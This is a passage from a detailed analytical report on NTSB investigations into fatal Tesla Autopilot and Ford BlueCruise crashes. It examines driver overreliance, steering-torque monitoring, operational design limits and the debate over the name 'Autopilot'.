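None of this shows that Huang was holding the phone or looking at it in the last six seconds. His wife said that he loved to play games on his phone but never did so while driving, and the logs make the second part hard to believe. The board concluded in finding 6 that he "most likely" failed to react because the game distracted him. AP's *NTSB driver in fatal Tesla crash was playing video game* reported that Huang was playing at the time of the crash, and Sumwalt, less careful than the board's finding, said at the meeting that this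 was "precisely what we found".

Judged by steering-wheel torque, Huang was a far more attentive driver than Brown. Autopilot was on for the last 18 minutes and 55 seconds of Huang's drive. Over the whole trip, his car detected no torque on the wheel for 34.4 percent of the time that Autopilot was active, so it detected his hands for about two-thirds of that time. Brown's car detected his hands for 1.1 percent of the time that Autopilot was active.

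The car gave him two visual alerts, one of which escalated to an audible warning. ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash*, which summarises the NTSB's preliminary report, places them all more than 15 minutes before the impact. His hands came off the wheel several times after that for more than 10 seconds, but the car gave no further warnings because none of these periods reached its three-minute limit. In the last minute, it detected his hands on the wheel three times, for a total of 34 seconds. That is 57 percent of the time, slightly less than over the whole drive, so there is no sign in the log that he took extra care as he approached the gore. The car did not detect his hands in the last six seconds.

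A shorter timer would not have helped. Huang's hands had been off the wheel for only six seconds, while Tesla's tighter schedule of June 2018 still allowed 10 or more and the European rules the NTSB cited for comparison allowed 15. The June update also added an immediate alert for when the car detects no hands and finds the lane lines unusual, which fit this crash more closely. NTSB staff told the board that even a limit of zero seconds would not be good enough with torque as the measure.

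### Why the board found overreliance and ruled out unfamiliarity

The board's probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board added that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed by making his "complacency and inattentiveness" easier. Huang's car caused the danger, whereas Brown's had only failed to prevent a crash.

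In Finding 1, the board ruled out the following as factors in Huang's actions: his licence and qualifications, his health, fatigue, drink and drugs, the weather, and "familiarization with the vehicle and roadway". It explains the last of these in two sentences, saying that he was familiar with the car's automation and very familiar with the road. The board does not discuss the text message here, though it is the strongest support for the finding.

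Investigators made a detailed case for distraction but a much shorter one for overreliance, a word that appears in none of the 23 findings. An NTSB slide presentation on the crash says in one line that the driver's lack of response "indicates distraction and overreliance on automation". At the meeting, staff added that Autosteer keeps the car in its lane so well most of the time that drivers let their minds wander or deliberately pick up a phone.

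Overreliance on Autopilot plausibly explains Huang's behavior, but the evidence does not distinguish it from ordinary phone use. Many people use phones while driving cars that cannot steer themselves. The NTSB cited a survey estimating that 9.7 percent of American drivers were using some type of phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018. Nobody reported whether Huang also played on drives without Autopilot. The kind of game he played is evidence of overreliance, because it appears to need the player's hands and would be very hard to play for minutes at a time while steering. He played it every working morning that week with Autopilot on, including the morning when he had to pull the car back from the median.

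The board had partly attributed Brown's use of Autopilot to a lack of understanding, but by 2020 its staff had moved away from that explanation. At the meeting, board member Thomas Chapman asked how many people read owner's manuals or heed warnings. Staff answered that research showed many drivers did not understand their systems, but that in the four Tesla crashes under review lack of knowledge "was really not an issue". They suggested the problem may have been adherence. This was a spoken answer, not a finding, and it fits Huang better than Brown.

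### The ergonomists' objection

Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a professional body for specialists in how people work with machines, criticized the Mountain View report in *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*. The paper accepts the report's facts and agrees that the car monitored its driver badly, but disputes finding 1 and the use of the word "distraction".

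On finding 1, the institute argued that the board had taken familiarity to mean knowing how to operate the system. Huang certainly knew that. But his idea of what Autopilot could do came from all the hours in which it had worked, so his familiarity may have led him to trust it too much. Even the near misses could have made him more confident that the next one would end without a collision, since each of them had.

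The NTSB's probable cause and its Finding 1 are in tension. The probable cause refers to Huang's complacency, and he could not have become complacent about a car he did not know. Finding 1 makes sense only if it means that a lack of familiarity played no part in the crash. Read literally, it also rules out the process that the board's staff described at the meeting.

The institute is less convincing when it also names a lack of system understanding as a contributing factor, because the same passage acknowledges Huang's "knowledge that the system had previously had sensor issues" at that spot. If he lacked any understanding, it was of how badly a failure could end. He had always intervened within two seconds, so he had never seen what the car would do if he didn't.

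Huang was well aware of one of the two limits that led to his death, but he could easily have been mistaken about the other, which was that the emergency braking would not respond to the barrier. The manual warned him never to depend on the braking, but NHTSA's consumer website listed the 2017 Model X as having forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that met the agency's criteria. A buyer would have had to look up the test procedure to learn how little those criteria covered.

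The second dispute is over whether Huang was "distracted", since he chose to play a game. The institute reasoned that distraction draws people away from their main task, and that Huang had turned away voluntarily and may have stopped treating driving as his main task. It preferred "inattention", and warned that alerts meant to regain a driver's attention may fail if the driver is no longer really driving. The two visual alerts and one chime Huang received had, at best, a short-lived effect.

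The word matters because it affects the remedy. If the phone was the problem, phone makers can lock games while a car is moving, but if the car made it easy to stop driving, the carmaker has to act. The board asked phone makers for an automatic lock-out, and NHTSA and SAE for a driver-monitoring standard. A lock-out would probably have stopped Huang's game whichever description is right. The institute went further than the board, arguing that a partially automated system without proven driver monitoring should not operate at all.

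It also wanted regulators to consider compulsory training. Huang's case gives little support to that, because he already knew what he most needed to know, which was where the system failed, and had told a friend about it. The review of complacency research that the NTSB cited found that practice does not eliminate complacency.

### What this does to the explanation from the name

Neither the report's section on driver distraction nor its section on driver monitoring criticizes the name "Autopilot" or mentions Tesla's marketing. The distraction section covers phones, employers' policies and torque on the steering wheel. The monitoring section comes closest to criticizing what drivers are told when it notes that manuals "require" hands on the wheel while the cars allow minutes without them. Homendy's concurring statement, which all the other members joined, is about NHTSA's inaction. It refers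 to misuse of technology by drivers and manufacturers but does not discuss product names. None of the nine new recommendations calls for a different name, different advertising or clearer instructions.

Sumwalt came closer in his opening remarks at the meeting. He told owners of partially automated cars that they did not own a self-driving car, "so don't pretend that you do", and spoke of the "supposed self-driving mode". The Almanac's reporter wrote that such systems should not be branded as autonomous and that the board had wider concerns about marketing. In the remarks the Almanac quotes, Sumwalt said only that the car was not self-driving and that nobody could buy one that was. His complaint was with drivers who treat such a car as self-driving. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations Todays ADAS Systems* (2020) quotes him saying that the lessons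 were "as much about people" as about technology.

In its discussion of misinformation, CIEHF mentioned criticism of the word "Autopilot", a 2020 ruling against Tesla by a Munich court, and YouTube videos that show dangerous use as entertainment. Huang watched videos about Autopilot, possibly including some of this kind, but nobody has reported which ones. The institute offered no evidence that the name had affected him.

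In his statement on Williston, Christopher Hart argued that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to conclude that they need not pay attention. That argument is very hard to apply to Huang at that interchange, because he already knew what a more modest name would have conveyed. He had heard that he must hold the wheel, had accepted a screen stating that the car was not autonomous, and had written four days earlier that it had almost driven him into the median.

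A weaker version of the argument is still possible. The name, or Tesla's publicity, could have raised his general trust in the car enough to make a game seem reasonable on the other 28 minutes of the drive. He would then have had to remember the gore in time, and someone absorbed in a game may not notice where he is. This would explain how he could know about the gore and still not be watching when he reached it. But the game, the car's usual reliability and the three-minute timer explain it equally well without the name, and the investigation found nothing that would separate these influences.

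Huang was not typical of Tesla owners either. Homendy told the meeting that she had joined the Facebook group he belonged to and found many members who did not know they were using Autopilot where they should not. A staff member agreed that people understand roughly what the technology does but not its limits. Better information might well help those drivers, but Huang's crash shows that a driver can have that information and still die.

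Drivers also rely too much on systems with other names. The NTSB (2026) concluded in March 2026 that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 of cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. Homendy, by then the board's chair, said at the hearing that people rely too much on such systems and pay more attention to their phones and screens than to the road, according to WPXI's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve safety*. The name "BlueCruise" does not suggest an aircraft that flies itself, although hands-free driving may itself invite trust. The crashes show that drivers can come to rely too much on such systems without the name "Autopilot", but not that the name has no effect.

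## Delray Beach, 2019–2020: the Williston crash repeated

The third fatal crash closely resembled the first. On 1 March 2019, less than three years after Joshua Brown's death, Jeremy Banner was driving to work in his Tesla Model 3 near Delray Beach, Florida, when a truck crossed the highway in front of him. Neither he nor Autopilot braked, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. Banner, a 50-year-old father of four, died. The main source is a 15-page NTSB brief, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), which includes a probable cause but no numbered findings or new recommendations.

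### Twelve seconds

Banner left home at about 6:05 a.m. and had driven 9.6 miles when he reached the entrance to Pero Family Farms, a large agricultural business on US Highway 441. The road there has two lanes each way, an earth median and a speed limit of 55 mph. It was 6:17, four minutes before the start of civil twilight, and the junction had no street lighting. The weather was clear and the road dry.

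A truck with an empty 53-foot trailer came down the farm's driveway from Banner's right. Its driver slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. A car in the left lane passed in front of him about four seconds before the crash, and he then pulled out at about 11 mph, meaning to cross the southbound lanes and turn north. He told investigators that the vehicle in the right lane had "flickered" its lights, which he took as an offer to let him go. He also said he found speeds hard to judge in the dark. The flicker did not come from Banner, whose headlights stayed on low beam for at least the last 45 seconds before the crash.

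Banner switched on TACC, set to 69 mph, 12.3 seconds before the impact, and switched on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car last detected his hands on the wheel 7.7 seconds before the impact. He did not brake or steer. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and rolled on for 1,680 feet. The truck driver felt a push, found scuff marks and debris on his trailer, and phoned his company to report a hit-and-run.

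Some of these figures differ slightly from those the board first published in May 2019. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY19FH008* gave the speed as about 68 mph and the distance as about 1,600 feet. It also described the truck as slowing while it crossed the southbound lanes, whereas in the brief the truck slowed before crossing and the trailer's brakes came on only briefly, about a second before impact. These differences don't change the story much, but a looser paraphrase in the press mattered more. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, wrote that Banner's hands weren't on the steering wheel, when the board had written only that the car did not detect them there.

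Banner had much less time to react than Brown. He was travelling at 69 mph, about 100 feet a second, and was some 400 feet away when the car in the left lane cleared the truck's path. The Washington Post's *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash* calculated from published braking tests that he could have avoided the collision by braking 1.6 seconds before it. With a second and a half to react, he needed to recognise the danger about three seconds before impact, or within a second or so of the truck pulling out. He did not have to stop, because the back of the trailer would have left his lane about two seconds later.

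The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That is probably right, since video shows the truck coming along the driveway before it crossed. But the board did not determine how early a driver could have made out the truck in the dark, and it cautioned that the images from the car's camera do not show exactly what Banner would have seen.

Speed mattered too, although the board left it out of the probable cause. If the car had covered the same stretch at the 55 mph limit, it would have reached the driveway about three seconds later, and the trailer would probably have been out of the lane. Tesla's software let Banner set a speed of 69 mph, as it had let Brown set 74.

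As with Brown's car, Tesla had not designed forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, and it told the NTSB they were not meant to prevent crashes at high speeds either. Emergency braking required the camera and radar to detect the same object. The camera software did not track the truck consistently, and its detections never matched the radar's. A former Autopilot employee told The Washington Post that in 2021 Tesla still had staff labelling images of trucks seen from the side, because in some camera views a trailer could seem to float 20 feet above the road, like an overpass.

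### What the board knew about Banner

Banner had owned the car for three months at most. His wife told investigators he had researched Teslas for several years before buying one. She had ridden with him when he used Autopilot and described him as vigilant. The board wrote that he drove the route to work daily and was familiar with both the road and the car's control systems. His family said he slept well. Tests found no alcohol or common drugs, and his phone records show he was not talking or texting.

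The brief contains almost nothing else about his experience. The board did not report whether he had read the manual or knew that Autopilot could miss crossing traffic, or how he had used the system on earlier mornings. Investigators had searched 15 days of Walter Huang's data for earlier trouble at the spot where he crashed, but for Banner there is only his wife's description of drives she was on, and he was alone on 1 March.

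Banner's widow sued Tesla. The Florida Fourth District Court of Appeal's *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025) sets out Tesla's argument that Banner was a software engineer who repaired and rebuilt his own cars. He had bought an option called Enhanced Autopilot, declined another called Full Self Driving Capability, and accepted Tesla's notice that Autosteer was for highways without cross-traffic. His estate alleged that he did not know the car could not safely avoid other vehicles in its path.

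Tesla had an obvious interest in making Banner look well informed. But he turned down an option named Full Self Driving, so he probably knew that the one he bought did less. He may not have known that it could drive him into the side of a truck.

Banner's estate blamed Tesla's publicity for misleading him. According to the Post, around the time of the purchase Tesla's website had a video with a caption that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Nobody has shown that Banner watched it, but he had spent years researching the brand and may well have.

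In 2023 the trial judge found evidence that Tesla had "engaged in a marketing strategy that painted the products as autonomous" and called the crash "eerily similar" to Brown's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He allowed the estate to seek punitive damages, but the appeal court reversed his order in February 2025. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (2025), so no jury decided what Banner had understood. The board did not discuss the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's marketing in its brief.

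### Whether ten seconds can show overreliance

The board gave one sentence of reasoning on overreliance. It wrote that the lack of torque on the steering wheel for 7.7 seconds indicated that the driver had disengaged, "likely due to overreliance on the Autopilot system". In the probable cause, the board dropped "likely" and described Banner's inattention as "due to overreliance on automation".

The steering torque data is weak evidence that Banner was inattentive. The board had called torque a poor measure of driver engagement in the Williston report, and 7.7 seconds without detected torque was well within what Tesla allowed. At 69 mph, the first alert came after about 25 seconds, when the car would have travelled more than 2,530 feet. The truck had not yet pulled out for roughly the first half of the 7.7 seconds. The stronger evidence is that Banner did nothing in the last three or four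 seconds, and the board inferred overreliance mainly from that.

A driver can be inattentive without trusting the car too much. Going by the General Motors figures that NHTSA cited after Williston, Banner's lapse may not have been much longer than an ordinary glance away from the road. Drivers without any automation also hit trucks that pull out in front of them. Ten seconds is too short for complacency to set in, so if Banner had grown complacent, it happened over the previous weeks, and the brief has no data on them.

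Two facts do suggest that the driver trusted the car. It stopped detecting his hands on the wheel about two seconds after he engaged Autosteer, which suggests that he switched it on to let go. He also engaged it on a road that Tesla's instructions ruled out, which counts as overreliance if the term includes using a system where it was not designed to work. But the car let him do so, and Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that at least some users will conclude that a system is meant to work wherever it turns on.

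Overreliance is therefore a reasonable explanation of Banner's behaviour, but the evidence for it is weaker than in any of the board's other Autopilot cases. For that reason, the board should have kept the word "likely" in the probable cause.

### Who decides where Autopilot may be used

The board had much stronger evidence for its criticism of where Autopilot could run. The five miles of US 441 around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways and 17 median crossings, and the farm's security officers estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day. The board judged the road "clearly outside" Autopilot's operational design domain, but the software did not stop Banner from using it there.

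In the brief, the board quoted Tesla's position from the Mountain View investigation, that with a Level 2 system "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". This is hard to reconcile with a manual that lists the roads Autopilot was designed for. It also fits poorly with the Banner case, where, according to the Post, Tesla's lawyers stressed that Autopilot was not designed to detect cross-traffic reliably. A driver who decides where to use Autopilot has to know what it cannot detect, and remember this on a road where the car lets him turn it on. The board answered that current Level 2 cars can determine automatically whether a road is suitable.

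The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It listed as contributing factors Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It also cited NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers build such limits into Level 2 cars.

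The board had asked NHTSA for that in 2017, in recommendation H-17-38. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to develop a method, but would use its authority if it found a defect trend or incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". The board classified this reply as unacceptable. Delray Beach shows the problem with waiting for a malfunction, because on Tesla's account the emergency braking there performed as designed.

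*Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020), an Associated Press report carried by Insurance Journal, noted that it was unusual for the NTSB to blame another federal agency. That agency, NHTSA, responded by pointing to an earlier statement, which said that it would review the NTSB's report and that every vehicle on sale required a human driver to stay in control at all times.

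A limit on road type would have kept Autosteer off on US 441, but it is less certain that this would have saved Banner. If he stopped watching the road because the car was steering, he would probably have kept watching without Autosteer. But if something else drew his eyes away for three seconds, he could still have hit the truck.

The board released the brief on 19 March 2020. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Delray Beach "marks the third fatal vehicle crash we have investigated" in which a driver's overreliance on Autopilot and the system's operational design had led to tragic consequences. He added that distraction had made the overreliance worse at Mountain View. Electrek's *Tesla takes some criticism for deaths in Autopilot crashes, NTSB says*, which printed his statement, summarized the board's view as being that the main causes were unrelated to Tesla. That is a poor summary,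 because the probable cause includes overreliance on Tesla's system. Sumwalt's statement does not mention the truck driver, whom the board had named first.

### Culver City: a driver who could answer questions

The NTSB had also found overreliance in a crash that hurt nobody. On 22 January 2018, two months before Huang's crash, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 31 mph on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The board issued its probable cause in September 2019. Because the driver survived, investigators could ask him what he had understood about Autopilot, which they could not do in the three fatal cases.

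The fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights on while its crew responded to an earlier collision. The Tesla was following a large vehicle that moved out of the lane three to four seconds before the crash. TACC then detected nothing ahead and accelerated the car from 21 mph towards the set speed of 80 mph. Forward collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, and emergency braking did not activate. Huang's car had sped up in much the same way after it stopped following the car in front.

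According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds of that time. It detected none in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but he received no alert because the car had slowed to below 25 mph, and at that speed the software allowed ten minutes without detecting hands. Fortune (2019) quoted Tesla's reply that its monitoring "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive". The car had reminded him four times in the last 14 minutes, but the reminders had no lasting effect.

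The driver said he had a bagel and coffee with him and kept a light touch on the wheel, with his hand resting on his knee. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. He denied using his phone, and the records did not establish whether he had. He said he never saw the fire truck.

He had owned the car for about six months. He had not read the manual, though a Tesla salesman had shown him how to use the system. He told investigators that he had chosen a Tesla because of Autopilot and found it reliable, but that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself.

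This is the only comment a driver made about the name in any of the four investigations. He made it after the crash, so hindsight may have shaped it. If it is accurate, he had not drawn the conclusion from the name that Christopher Hart feared the public would draw, but he stopped watching the road anyway. His remark that Autopilot was reliable is a better clue to why he stopped.

The board attributed the Culver City crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance, to Autopilot's design, and to his use of the system in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance. It made the design part of the probable cause, whereas in the fatal crashes it listed the design as a contributing factor. Limiting Autopilot to certain types of road would not have prevented this crash or the one in Mountain View, because both happened on divided freeways, where Tesla intended the system to be used.

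### The four crashes compared

The hands-off times below run up to the moment of impact.

| | Williston, May 2016 | Culver City, January 2018 | Mountain View, March 2018 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Divided highway with crossroads and driveways | Freeway carpool lane | Freeway carpool lane | Divided highway with crossroads and driveways |
| Last sign of the driver's hands | 1 min 51 s before (a change of cruise speed) | 3 min 41 s before | About 6 s before | 7.7 s before |
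| Evidence of what the driver knew | His own videos testing Autopilot; accounts from friends and family | His interview: had not read the manual; knew the car did not fully drive itself | His text message about the same spot, four days earlier | His wife's account; Tesla's arguments in court |
| Overreliance in the probable cause | Inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation" | "Inattention and overreliance" on the driver-assistance system | Distraction, likely by a game, and overreliance on Autopilot | Inattention "due to overreliance on automation" |
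| The name "Autopilot" | Criticised in Hart's separate statement, not in the findings | Called inaccurate by the driver; no comment from the board | No criticism in the findings | No criticism |

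## What Tesla and other manufacturers did with the recommendations, 2017–2026

The NTSB sent Tesla two recommendations from its Williston report almost a year and a half before Jeremy Banner died in March 2019. If Tesla had followed one of them, H-17-41, Autosteer would not have operated on the road he was driving on. Five other manufacturers received the same recommendations and responded, but Tesla did not, though it kept changing its software.

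### What the board asked for

The NTSB sent H-17-41 and H-17-42 to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. In H-17-41, it asked them for "system safeguards that limit the use of automated vehicle control systems" to the conditions those systems were designed for. In H-17-42, it asked them to sense the driver's engagement better and to alert drivers who were not engaged. It sent H-17-43 to two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers, because companies that did not yet make Level 2 cars might soon start.

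All three recommendations concern what the car does. The board had just found that Joshua Brown either did not know or did not follow the manual's guidance, but it did not ask anyone to rewrite a manual, add a warning or rename a product.

The board's reasoning, spread over two reports, was roughly that an instruction works only if the driver reads it, remembers it, recognises that it applies to the road ahead and chooses to obey, while software that can identify the type of road doesn't depend on the driver doing any of this. In the Williston report, the board quoted David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, who had told a government meeting in November 2016 that such systems should enforce their own limits instead of relying on users.

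In its Mountain View report, the NTSB applied this argument directly to Tesla. Tesla's approach assumed that drivers would always pay attention and would know enough to choose the right roads. Because it was foreseeable that some drivers would fail at both, the board wrote, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail".

The argument is strong for restricting where the system can be used but weaker for keeping drivers attentive, because a map can't make a driver watch the road on a freeway. The car has to detect that the driver has stopped watching and respond, and the board's own evidence suggests this is hard. It cited an NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when the car prompted them after 2 seconds of disengagement than after 7. Alerts that used two senses, such as sight and sound, were also better than alerts that used one at getting drivers to take back control when the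 car unexpectedly changed lanes. But NHTSA's defect investigators had found that most crashes leave a driver less than 3 seconds to notice the danger and react. Frequent alerts may teach drivers to look up more often, but an alert will seldom arrive in time to prevent an imminent crash.

Tesla's claim that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on undivided roads is a coherent objection to H-17-41. Such a driver might well lose something if the car refused to help on a country road. But the objection depends on the driver being attentive, and H-17-42 asked Tesla for a better way to check that. If Tesla wanted to reject the limit on where Autopilot could be used, it had more reason to accept the request about monitoring.

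### Five replies and one silence

Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo wrote back to the NTSB about the steps they were taking. Levin and Beene (2019) reported in *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* that the NTSB had graded the recommendation to these companies "Open-Acceptable", which means it approved of a company's plans and was waiting for the company to complete them. Tesla's grade was "Open-Awaiting Response".

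The board's discussion of H-17-41 in the Mountain View report does not describe what the five companies did, so an acceptable grade is weak evidence about their cars. In 2017 those cars shared one of Autopilot's main weaknesses, which was judging the driver's engagement by steering-wheel torque. The NTSB listed an Infiniti (Nissan's luxury brand), a Mercedes-Benz, a BMW, an Audi (part of Volkswagen) and a Volvo that did this.

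Other manufacturers' driver-assistance systems had some of the same steering problems. AAA, the American motoring club, tested a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on public highways in 2018. The systems did best on open freeways and struggled in moderate traffic, and most could not stay in their lane on curves.

Other manufacturers also borrowed the word "pilot" from aviation. In the AAA test, Volvo's system was called Pilot Assist and Nissan's was called ProPILOT Assist. The European Transport Safety Council's summary of the Williston findings, *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, also mentions a Mercedes-Benz system called Drive Pilot. The board asked all of these companies for the same two changes, whatever they called their products.

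Tesla had contact with the NTSB despite not officially responding to its recommendations. It began the Mountain View investigation as a formal party, which allowed its engineers to assist the investigators. The NTSB withdrew that status on 11 April 2018 because Tesla had broken the party agreement, but Tesla's general counsel's office kept answering technical questions. Tesla also told investigators about changes to its alerts, which it said were meant to improve driver engagement. The board recorded this in a footnote but still counted Tesla as the only one of the six manufacturers that had not officially responded.

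On 25 February 2020 the board repeated both recommendations to Tesla and lowered their grade to "Open—Unacceptable Response". It also found that, unless Tesla limited Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, use outside them was foreseeable and the risk of further crashes would remain.

In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, by then the board's chair, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked him to act on the two recommendations the board had made four years earlier. She also objected that Tesla was extending a more ambitious system to city streets before acting on them. The board pressed NHTSA, the regulator, that year too. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) listed driver monitoring and limits on where a system may operate among eight "foundational" safety issues. NHTSA was then mostly concerned with more highly automated vehicles,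 and the board argued that the agency could learn from the cars already on the road.

The current status of the recommendations is harder to establish. The NTSB's web page on its work with automated vehicles, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, lists H-17-41 and H-17-43 together, with a single closure date of 15 September 2024. The closure note refers to one recommendation and directly follows H-17-43, so it most likely means that one, the request to the trade associations. The page gives no closure date for H-17-42. It also does not grade each manufacturer separately, so it is unclear whether Volkswagen or Volvo, for example, has finished what it promised, or whether Tesla's 2020 grade of "unacceptable" still stands.

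### What Tesla changed in its cars

Tesla changed Autopilot's driver checks several times, starting a year before the recommendations. The table lists the main changes before the December 2023 recall.

| Update | What changed | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, September 2016 | Above 45 mph, the first alert came after 2 minutes without hands on the wheel, or 3 behind another vehicle (previously 1 to 5). From 8 to 45 mph it came after 10 minutes (previously there was normally none). Three warnings shut Autosteer off. | Earlier reminders, and a penalty for collecting warnings |
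| 2018.10.4, March 2018 | The camera software read faded lane lines and sharper curves better. | None directly; the steering improved |
| 2018.23, June 2018 | The first alert came after 60 seconds at 25 mph, falling to 10 seconds at 90 mph, and sooner if the lane lines looked unusual. | Earlier reminders |
| 2018.23, June 2018 | A function called Drivable Space sounded a chime and braked hard when the camera judged that the road ahead was blocked. | The car acted for the driver |
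| May 2021 | The cabin camera began to check for inattention. | Alerts based on more than the hands |

The penalty in version 8 was the only one of these changes that could disable Autosteer for a driver who was still responding to the alerts. A chime sounded six times on Brown's last drive, so under version 8 he would have lost Autosteer well before he reached Williston, unless the penalty had led him to touch the wheel sooner.

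On Walter Huang's car, Autosteer shut off only after three audible warnings within an hour. A driver who put a hand on the wheel every time the visual warning flashed would never get an audible one. According to Levin and Beene, Huang got one on his last drive, and the Culver City driver got one in the last 14 minutes of his drive. Tesla told them that its monitoring "prohibits the use of Autopilot when warnings are ignored". That was true, but neither man had ignored enough warnings to shut Autosteer off, and neither reacted to what was in front of him.

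Version 8 also made the timing of the alerts depend partly on the type of road. This was the closest Tesla came to following H-17-41 in those years, but it fell well short because road type affected only the timing, and the software still counted the highway where Brown died as a preferred road.

The NTSB called the June 2018 warning timings "likely inadequate to prevent most crashes". The critical events in all four Autopilot crashes had taken less than 10 seconds. European rules were stricter at most speeds. Under a United Nations regulation, a lane-keeping system had to show a visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go. By 30 seconds part of the warning had to turn red and a sound had to start, and after 30 more seconds an emergency signal had to follow. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe met these limits, so it could evidently program a tighter schedule than the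 one in Banner's car.

Tesla's Drivable Space function could warn the driver up to 2.5 seconds before the car reached an obstacle, and drivers could not turn it off while Autopilot was running. Huang's car was about 245 feet from the barrier 2.5 seconds before the crash, and hard braking from its speed takes a little under 200 feet, so in theory the car could have stopped if the camera had recognised the barrier in time. Tesla, however, said the function was mainly meant to alert the driver and make a crash less severe.

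Tesla's use of the cabin camera was its closest step to what H-17-42 recommended. Tesla announced in its release notes that the camera above the rear-view mirror could now detect an inattentive driver and sound an alert while Autopilot was on. Banner's Model 3 already had such a camera in 2019, but Tesla was not yet using it to check attention. Older versions of the Model S and Model X, including Brown's and Huang's cars, had no cabin camera, so a software update could not add this check.

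Tesla had made its reminders more frequent and improved its steering, but none of the changes in the table prevented drivers from switching on Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic. None added a warning that the car might not detect a truck crossing in front of it.

### Cameras and mapped roads in other cars

Other companies already had better ways to sense drivers' attention when the board made its request. In the Williston report, the NTSB described Super Cruise in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which tracked the driver's head with infrared light and a small camera on the steering column. General Motors, which owns Cadillac, also confined Super Cruise to divided highways that it had mapped. Toyota had put eye tracking in its Lexus cars, and Volvo had announced plans for it. Neither General Motors nor Toyota was among the six companies that received H-17-41 and H-17-42.

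Ford was not among them either, so the board's advice could have reached it only through H-17-43. Its BlueCruise system nevertheless has both features the board had in mind. It uses a camera to monitor the driver and works only on certain types of road. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 therefore help show how well those features, and a milder name than Autopilot, prevent overreliance.

BlueCruise has a hands-free mode, which drivers pay for by subscription, and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The hands-free mode works only on what Ford calls Blue Zones, which are highways with entrance and exit ramps that a supplier has mapped in detail. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the hands-required mode has no such restriction. It works at up to 113 mph, compared with 80 mph for the hands-free mode, and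 first alerts the driver after detecting no torque on the wheel for 15 seconds. A driver could therefore use it on a highway with farm entrances, much as Banner used Autopilot, but with an earlier reminder and a camera monitoring the driver.

The camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, the car gives an alert. At 75 mph, the car travels about 550 feet in that time.

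### The BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit two stopped cars, killing both drivers. In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

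Both crashes happened on the kind of road BlueCruise was meant for, so the mapped-road limit worked as intended but did not prevent them. The Philadelphia driver could use the hands-free mode in the work zone because Ford's software switched it off there only if the lanes closed or became too narrow.

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, likely by the car's navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the hands-free system and disengagement from driving. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by a phone, which it traced to overreliance and misuse. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending.

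The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence about trust in automation, because alcohol alone could explain why the driver failed to see two stopped cars at 3 in the morning. The San Antonio crash is better evidence because the board had a record of where the driver was looking, which it had lacked in every Autopilot crash. The record showed that the driver repeatedly glanced away from the road and spent very little time looking at it. This is much firmer evidence of inattention than torque on a steering wheel. Overreliance is still an inference from that inattention, since the board described the driver's overreliance as "excess dependence and failure to properly monitor the system", which describes conduct.

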